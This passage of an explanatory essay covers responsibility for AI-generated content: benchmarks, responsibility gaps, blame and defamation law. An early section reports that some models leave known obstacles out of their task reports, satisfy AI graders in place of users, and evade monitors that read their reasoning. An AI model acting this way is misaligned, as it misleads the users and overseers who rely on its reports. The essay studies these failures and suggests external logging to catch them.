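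The company Cognition built a benchmark around this decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that AI models have shown they can write correct code, and that the more useful question is whether a maintainer would merge it. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, an agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. Its solution is then checked against tests the agent hasn't seen and criteria written by maintainers. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, damages existing functions, is clean, and follows the project's conventions.

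A change can therefore lose marks for untidiness even if it works perfectly. A team like StrongDM's could argue that tidiness matters mainly to people who read code, and that nobody on the team does. That is a fair reply to complaints about style, but a weaker one to the risk of damaging existing functions. Agents that maintain the software later may also struggle with confusing code.

A team could turn a maintainer's objections into further tests, as the benchmark partly does. Those tests would still miss any objection nobody thought to write down, such as that a change works but solves a slightly different problem from the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November 2026. He says it can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted,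 and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment, but it suggests that when a second model judges an agent's work, the agent may satisfy the judge instead of the user.

### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

Many people read only the agent's account of what it did and don't examine the result. Every sentence in that account can be true, and it can still leave out the most important fact. In the bus example, the agent might write that it "built a chart comparing the last two winters" without mentioning that it couldn't open the audit.

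OpenAI found more omissions of this kind when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives the example of a missing file, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the subject under the heading "Blocker Deception".

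The result came from two tests, so it doesn't show how often omissions happen in ordinary use. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports a related complaint from some early users that the models declared tasks complete too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

A calculation with invented figures shows why omissions matter so much to someone who reads only reports. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 10% of its tasks, and let d be the share of those obstacles that it mentions. Among the reports that mention no obstacle, the share that hide one is

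0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9]

If the agent mentions 90% of its obstacles, about 1.1% of its clean reports omit one. If it mentions only 60%, that figure rises to 4.3%, while the share of all reports that mention an obstacle falls from 9% to 6%. The reader sees fewer problems and could easily conclude that the agent has improved.

OpenAI reduced the omissions substantially by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. The owner of the bus site could similarly ask the agent to list every source it failed to open. This makes a full account more likely, but the owner still relies on the agent to give one. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal what was left out either, because in some of OpenAI's tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

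A more dependable method is to have ordinary software record each file the agent tries to open and whether the attempt succeeds. The software can then hold the bus page automatically if the agent never managed to open the audit, whatever the agent reports. This won't catch an agent that opens the audit and copies the wrong column, so someone still has to compare the figures.

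## Who is responsible when nobody read the output

Suppose nobody compares the figures, and the bus page goes online with the two winters reversed. The bus company loses a contract because of it, and its managers want to know who is responsible. They could be asking who is answerable, who is at fault, or who is liable. People are answerable if others can fairly demand an explanation from them, which usually depends on their role. They are at fault if they did something wrong or failed to do something they should have done, and liable if the law requires them to pay or otherwise make amends.

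Being at fault and owing compensation often go together, but they don't have to. A driver who reads messages at the wheel and arrives safely is at fault but owes nobody compensation. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake without having done anything wrong.

### What a person takes on by choosing the input

The philosopher Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), proposes that people are morally answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck and no fault of his own. Every driver has an obligation to avoid hitting people, so the parents can ask him to explain what happened, and he would disrespect them by saying it had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer,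 though "I did my best" may be enough.

An editor who hands over the bus audit and lets software publish the result meets both parts of the test. The summary exists because of the editor's choice, and people who publish factual claims are obliged to guard against false ones. A Washington Post listener who taps "politics" also chooses an input, and so helps cause a faulty podcast, but has no such obligation. Choosing the input therefore makes someone answerable only if they also have a role such as editor or publisher. An editor keeps that role even without reading the text, just as a publisher can hold editorial responsibility under the EU's AI Act for articles that nobody reviewed.

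A byline is weak evidence of who holds that role. Tobitt reports that Cleveland.com published a story under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed any of it. The site later said it had added her name in error. Until May 2026, the network Brown Brothers Media published articles under the names of people who didn't exist, so a reader with a complaint could not have reached the named author.

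Picking the audit was sensible, so any fault lies in the decision to publish the summary unread. Baum and colleagues distinguish two replies an answerable person can give to avoid blame. A justification shows that the conduct was not wrong, for example because the publisher had tested a template on thousands of items and found almost no errors. An excuse admits that something went wrong but explains why blame would be unfair, for example because the supplier had replaced the model without telling anyone. "I didn't read it" is neither, because the editor has to explain the decision not to read.

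The table applies the three ideas to the bus case. The last column is rough, since liability varies by country and contract.

| Person | Answerable? | At fault? | Liable to the bus company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor who picked the audit and let the summary go out unread | Yes | Probably, if a check was affordable | Possibly, along with the publisher |
| Publisher who was on holiday | Yes, because of the role | Only if the publisher set up or tolerated a careless process | Often the first target of a lawsuit |
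| Supplier of the model | Yes, for how the model works | If it ignored or hid a known weakness | Depends on the law and the contract |
| Reader who had asked for a story about buses | No | No | No |

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results. Otherwise, the manufacturer is.

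A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience its makers never saw. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so it can't justly be blamed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

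In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, he considers the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify each result. He rejects it because nobody would need the machine if an expert could always be there to check it.

This seems wrong for many content pipelines, because checking can take much less work than writing. Reporters at Bergens Tidende, for instance, can check a short version of their own story faster than they could write one. A summary can also wait in a queue, while a lift has to keep moving. An editor who publishes without checking has usually decided to save time, and had full control over that decision.

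Matthias could reply that the editor can't know which summary will be wrong. He argues that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible. But we often hold people responsible for risks they know only as percentages. A restaurant that serves oysters from a batch in which one in ten is bad can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which oysters were bad. A responsibility gap is more plausible when no practical check would have revealed the error, or when the person in charge had no reason to expect one.

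Kiener argues that even these cases leave no gap in responsibility. Many people contribute to an accident with a self-driving vehicle, including engineers, testers, designers and the user, and each had an obligation to guard against it. Each is therefore answerable, and adding more people excuses no one, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility. On this view, the bus company could demand explanations from the editor, the programmer who wrote the prompt and the supplier of the model.

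Kiener doesn't claim that this argument is conclusive, and other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so a blameless lorry driver, who has no reason to change how he drives, has nothing to answer for. Baum and colleagues side with Kiener, replying that the driver could respond to the reasons against the harm earlier, when he took precautions. Even if they are right, the bus company might receive three explanations but no money, since Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question.

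Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome when the choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs somebody and it may be a relief to leave the decision to a machine. His argument hardly applies to the owner of the bus site, because reporting two percentages in the right order isn't a tragic choice.

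### The moral crumple zone

If nobody clearly had control, people may blame whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two junior pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' errors. One report mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that plane.

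Elish acknowledges limits to the idea. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. She also writes about how the public perceives blame, not about who is legally liable. Operators also sometimes deserve part of the blame, so the concept works only with an independent estimate of how much control they had.

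By that standard, the owner of a news site who decides that nobody will read the stories isn't in a crumple zone, because the owner could have decided otherwise. A junior editor whom the owner tells to approve fifty articles a day may well be in one. If one of the articles libels somebody, the owner can truthfully say that the junior editor approved it.

Experiments suggest that people can also blame the AI. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people who see something like a human mind in an AI blame it more for wrongdoing, and warned that companies could use it as a scapegoat. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), the results varied with the scenario. In one condition, participants' blame ratings averaged 94 for the human and 25 for the AI. In some hacking scenarios, however, they put more blame on whichever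 one had carried out the hacking.

A court can't make software pay damages, so any blame placed on an AI has to shift to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested who receives it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, each in two of four cases, including one about a bad weight-loss plan and one about a leaked manuscript. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and divided the blame again.

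In the first round, 36% of participants put some blame on the AI. In the second, part of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on the measure. Under the usual American approach, a victim with 1% of the fault for a $100,000 loss still recovers $99,000. Under an older rule called contributory negligence, the same victim recovers nothing, so even a small shift of blame onto the victim can be expensive. The participants were reading short descriptions, while a real jury would hear evidence and argue about it.

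### Who took the blame in three cases

On 1 May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that had quoted the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre attacking "turncoats". He had not said this; an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. The editors wrote that "the reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned."

This blames the nearest person, but it doesn't seem to be a case of a crumple zone, because the reporter had the tool's answer on screen, could have looked for the speech and chose to use the words. The fault may not have been the reporter's alone. An editor could have asked where the quotation came from before publication, and the false quotation stayed up for more than two weeks. In any case, the newspaper answered for the article by publishing the correction.

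In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an opinion article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised the US Treasury Secretary. Many readers suspected that an AI had written it. Druckenmiller confirmed that he writes everything with AI, but denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected some of its suggestions. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message." *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the newspaper had not disclosed the use of AI. Paul Gigot, who edits the opinion pages, defended the article on the grounds that it gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion.

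Supplying the argument is input control, although it determines much more of the text than picking a topic would. Rejecting suggestions is closer to output review, since he had to read a suggestion to reject it, but it doesn't establish that he read the sentences he kept as carefully. If he did read the final text, he was unusually well placed to judge whether it expressed his opinion. He had no such advantage in checking its factual claims, which need the same checks as anyone else's.

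Other newspapers have treated similar articles differently. The Financial Times added a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, who had broken its rules by using AI to condense a longer draft. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an article by Professor Cath Ellis, although her university said she had given the AI 40,000 words of her own work. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 US newspapers whether they would follow the Journal, and none of those who replied would. Helen Jung of the Oregonian noted, however, that newspapers already print articles that communications staff write for executives and officials, according to *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a summary that an AI drafted and Abu-Fadel edited.

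These newspapers seem to disagree mainly about who should do the writing. Druckenmiller and Ellis both defended their articles in public, and a chief executive is answerable for a ghostwritten column too. An editor can reasonably insist on human prose, but needs a reason other than that nobody would take responsibility for machine-written prose.

In the third case, the consultancy Deloitte agreed in 2025 to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to Australia's employment department. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed references to works that don't exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model, and the department said the recommendations still stood. The firm had sold the report under its own name, so to get a refund the government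 didn't have to find out which employee had typed the prompt or skipped the check.

The government learned from the new disclosure how Deloitte had produced the report, but not who had judged its claims to be true. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues more generally that disclosure can reveal that an AI took part in the work, but can't establish who understands the resulting judgments, endorses them and answers for them.

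### Negligence and defamation

To win a negligence case in the United States, the injured party generally has to show that the other side owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused a loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the second requirement as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

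B < P × L

Suppose that one item in 1,000 from a pipeline contains a false statement that costs somebody $50,000, and that a review costs $10 and catches 70% of such statements. The review lowers the expected loss by 0.001 × 0.70 × $50,000, or $35 per item, which is more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent. For a template that makes such an error once in 100,000 items, the review would prevent a loss of only 35 cents per item, and a publisher could reasonably skip it. Courts rarely have figures this exact, but comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents helps to explain why failing to read the output is careless for only some pipelines.

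In the United States, a private person suing for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation, generally has to prove that the publisher was at least negligent. Public officials and public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires the publisher to have had serious doubts about the truth, and that failing to investigate isn't enough.

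This can favour publishers who don't read their output. If a summary falsely accuses a mayor of taking bribes, an editor who read it, had doubts and published it anyway could lose in court, while one who never read it might win, having had no doubts about the accusation. But in 1989 the Supreme Court treated deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice. The mayor's lawyer could argue that this covers a publisher who knows its system invents accusations and deliberately doesn't read the output.

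English law gives much less room for this defence. A commercial publisher can be liable for a defamatory statement without proof of carelessness, and the statutory defence for people who unknowingly spread one is not open to authors, editors or commercial publishers. Another defence covers statements on matters of public interest, but the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest, which is hard to claim about a sentence nobody had seen.

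Most rulings on AI-written statements so far concern technology companies. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, OpenAI warned its users about errors, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or acted with actual malice. A site that publishes a pipeline's output as news would find it harder to argue that readers knew not to believe it.

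Later decisions have gone against Google. In July 2026, it failed to get a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses a theory for proving it that he calls "sensational", in which Google's own chatbot allegedly incriminated the company. Such a statement would be weak evidence because the chatbot could have invented it as well.

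A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). American courts may get another chance to consider AI-generated content in a defamation case involving a University of Tennessee coach, which Satterfield describes in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (2026).

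### Answerable for a text without being its author

A person can be responsible for a text without owning the copyright, which depends on a different kind of contribution. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system determines how to express them. The same prompt can also produce many different results, and the Office didn't think that repeating or revising a prompt removes this variation. It had already refused to register a picture by Jason Allen, who said he had entered at least 624 prompts. People can still own what they add, such as their own words that remain recognisable in the output, or creative changes they make afterwards.

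In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The case concerned a picture whose owner named a machine as its sole author, so the appeals court didn't decide how much prompting would be enough to make a person the author.

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court took a more generous view. A man had made a portrait with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a blogger had published it without permission. The court found that the man's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments after seeing early results, reflected his own aesthetic judgment, so it recognised him as the author and awarded him 500 yuan. Chinese courts have since asked for more evidence. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a claim over AI-made pictures of butterfly-shaped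 chairs, and in 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected one from a user who couldn't produce records of the creative process.

Supplying the bus audit would almost certainly not make anyone the author of the summary in the United States, and probably not in China either. The editor would still be responsible for the summary, because that responsibility comes from deciding to publish it, whereas copyright comes from shaping the expression. A publisher that left the summary unread would therefore be responsible for its errors, even though a competitor in the United States could probably copy it freely.

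Agents make authorship even harder to settle. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) argues that after a long exchange between a user and an agent, it may be impossible to tell which of them produced a particular output. That would matter a lot in a copyright dispute, but much less to the bus company, which only needs to know who published the page.

### Credit, blame and readers' comfort

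The public seems to make a similar distinction. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. Some read that Robin wrote the post by hand, others that a standard language model wrote it, and others that the model had learned from Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

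For a helpful post, Robin got about 25 fewer points of credit for using the standard model than for writing by hand in the United States, 19 fewer in the United Kingdom and 12 fewer in China. For a harmful post, using the standard model made no clear difference to Robin's blame in the United States or China, but raised it by about 11 points in the United Kingdom. The Singapore results had no usable comparison with writing by hand. If the model had learned from Robin's own writing, Robin got nearly as much credit as for writing by hand.

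*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) describes people in Robin's position as "losing on both sides", because they share the credit with the system but take all the blame. The ratings are less unfair than this phrase suggests, because Robin did less of the work, which is a reason for less credit, but had the same duty to read the post properly before publishing it. One participant said that if you publish something under your name, "it's your responsibility." The harmful post was an extreme case, though, and people might judge Robin more gently for one reversed comparison in an otherwise sound article.

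Readers also care how much people take part in making the news. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% with news made mostly by people with some help from AI, and 62% with news made entirely by people. Adding a human overseer raised comfort by only nine points, perhaps because many people doubt that the overseer does much. Just a third thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The survey measured what people say, though, and some respondents may be comfortable reading AI-written summaries in practice.

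### Whether liability leads to more review, more labels or less news

A publisher that has to pay for errors can limit the cost by reviewing more, warning readers or publishing less. In the earlier figures, each item causes an expected loss of $50 to other people without review. Review costs the publisher $10 per item and reduces that expected loss to $15. Whether review saves the publisher money depends on the share r of these losses that it pays, since its cost per item in dollars is 50r without review and 10 + 15r with it.

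| Share of losses the publisher pays for | Cost per unread item | Cost per reviewed item | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.00 | $11.50 | Publish unread |
| 50% | $25.00 | $17.50 | Review |
| 100% | $50.00 | $25.00 | Review |

Review becomes cheaper for the publisher once it pays about 29% of the losses (10 / 35). Many victims never notice the false statement or can't afford to sue, so the real share may often be lower. For statements about American public figures, it could be close to zero. Liability can also lead a publisher to drop stories. If it pays half of the losses, an item that earns less than $17.50 isn't worth publishing even with review, and many routine local items may earn less.

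Labels can weaken or strengthen the incentive to review. Suppose a publisher that pays for half of the losses adds a warning that its articles may contain errors, and courts reduce its share to a quarter because of the warning. An unread item now costs the publisher $12.50 and a reviewed one $13.75, so it saves money by dropping review. If readers believe a false statement despite the label, the person it harms is worse off than before. The AI Act's labelling exception for reviewed articles gives publishers a reason to keep reviewing, since many readers dislike AI-written news.

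Organisations have responded to exposure in different ways. Politico shut down both of its tools after losing the arbitration, and Deloitte added a disclosure. Brown Brothers Media said that its human editors now review and approve articles before publication. In September 2026, the news site Futurism found what appeared to be fully AI-generated articles on the company's websites, including personal essays, under bylines such as "Space Daily Editorial Team".
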